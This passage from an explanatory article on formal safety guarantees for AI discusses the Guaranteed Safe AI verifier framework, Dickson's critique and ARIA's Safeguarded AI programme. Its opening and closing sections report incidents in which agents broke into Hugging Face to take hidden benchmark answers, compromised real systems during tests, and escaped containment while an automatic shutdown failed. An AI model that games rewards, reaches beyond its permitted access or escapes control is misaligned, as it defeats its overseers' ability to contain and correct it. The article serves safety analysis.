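In OpenAI's July case, an agent working on a benchmark broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers, according to Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that the agent was "rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not in the sense of having malicious goals. An agent with no wish to escape may still do so in pursuit of reward if something outside would raise its score.

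Fortune (2026) reports that this case led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this would have had no reason to treat the systems it reached as real. Anthropic had deliberately turned off its usual filters and monitoring for these tests, though the models had received their normal safety training. The earliest incidents took place in April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

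In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a related case from another evaluation. A Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. It had not escaped, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Only OpenAI's September case arose in training, while the agent was still exploring to learn. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more testing. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

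No safety theorem covered these agents, but the incidents are evidence against the idea that a test environment makes safe exploration unnecessary. A theorem that assumed a sealed environment would have stopped applying in all three cases in the table, and in Anthropic's case nobody would have known for about three months.

### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers hope to extend safety proofs from robots and water tanks to general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The system's outputs must pass the verifier before they can affect the world. The framework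 resembles a shield, but with a much larger model and a much more capable agent.

Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, distinguishes several kinds of result that a verifier might produce. It might prove a plain statement, such as that two subsystems never operate at the same time. It might prove a bound on a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a component gets hotter than 15 °C. Or it might produce an estimate that provably approaches a correct bound as the computation continues. Such an estimate is a much weaker result, because it may still be wrong whenever the computation stops.

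The verifier may also certify only a short period of operation at a time. If it has not approved the next period in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. In one version, the verifier only has to show that a cautious backup controller could still recover the system over the next few steps, as with the safety filter for the simulated car.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the framework will not give strong guarantees against the most serious threats any time soon. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas AI systems act in a physical world that nobody can describe completely.

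Dickson uses the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, as an example. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the program would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

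The harms that most concern AI safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. Suppose a machine that makes DNA must come with a proof that no sequence it produces will hurt anyone. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a new virus's effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take more than a million petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

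Dickson also doubts that people could check a proof about a physical machine. They could confirm each logical step and still not know whether the machine in front of them was the one the proof described. With a chatbot on a distant server, they could not even inspect the hardware.

Ammann replies that the model only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, not exact. Like a shield's model, it must include everything the real system could do, and it may include more. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. The model also doesn't need complete starting data, because it can allow for a range of starting conditions. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, adds in a reply to Dickson that the framework does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can refer to probabilities of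 harm.

Another commenter on Dickson's post objects that nobody has to simulate a human body to make DNA machines safer. A machine could come with a proof that it cannot produce certain known pathogens. This property is much easier to prove, but it doesn't cover new viruses, so a machine with a valid proof could still produce a harmful one.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can include enough possibilities to be correct and still allow useful actions. For the water tank, adding a valve that might stick open was enough to make every action unsafe. People are far less predictable than valves, and a commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. A model in which readers may do anything with a chatbot's answer would be sound, but the verifier would then have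 to reject almost every answer. The replies give no example of a model that avoids this problem, so for now the proposal is more convincing for a power station than for a chatbot.

A safety guarantee depends on the model, and a run-time monitor can detect at least some of the model's errors. Monitoring can therefore be useful even with a guarantee, although a different commenter in the same discussion argues that planning to monitor a system would be pointless if its designers really had one.

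### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this line of research since mid-2024. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

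The plan has changed considerably since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled funding for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann succeeded him. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), redirects the £18 million set aside for specialised AI to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents build models and proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It will end in late 2027.

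ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. First-round projects can run to their planned end, and one team is still working on medicine supply chains.

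ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It did not say that physical models had proved impossible. The programme will still produce less early evidence on Dickson's main objection, because software is much easier to describe in symbols than a power grid or a human body.

The same progress weakens another of Dickson's objections, that AI would help greatly with verification only once it was superintelligent. He accepted that AI could help find proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications. Ammann's plan partly supports him. As AI systems take over more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

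### What engineers gain from a proof

The best evidence that proofs help in practice comes from security. In the HACMS programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. This is evidence for verified software but not for safe learning, because the proofs were about fixed programs. Such proofs also take much more work as systems grow, a problem ARIA hopes AI can solve.

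The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found also count partly in favour of proofs. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none, although even mature unverified systems of the same type have many. Every bug was in the specifications, the tools or the connecting code, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. They could therefore build a testing kit that concentrated on these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They warn against generalising too far from three systems, but the study suggests that a proof can greatly reduce the amount of code that engineers have to check for mistakes.

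Without a proof, engineers have to rely on statistics. Fulton and colleagues argue that this is impractical for self-driving cars, because measuring the rate of rare accidents would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and even a small change to the software would mean starting again. They cite the fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car as evidence that designers can't assume a modified system is as safe as the original. With a proof, engineers can see which assumptions a modification affects and recheck them.

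A proof also gives engineers a list of conditions to monitor. For vehicles, Fulton and colleagues name three: the system locates the relevant objects correctly, the designers know what everyone else on the road might do, and the equations predict the effects of each action accurately enough. They recommend checking such assumptions continually while the system runs. The assumption that failed in Anthropic's tests would have been fairly easy to check by having a program try to connect to the internet before each run.

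Monitoring helps only if someone or something acts when an assumption fails. In OpenAI's September case, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.
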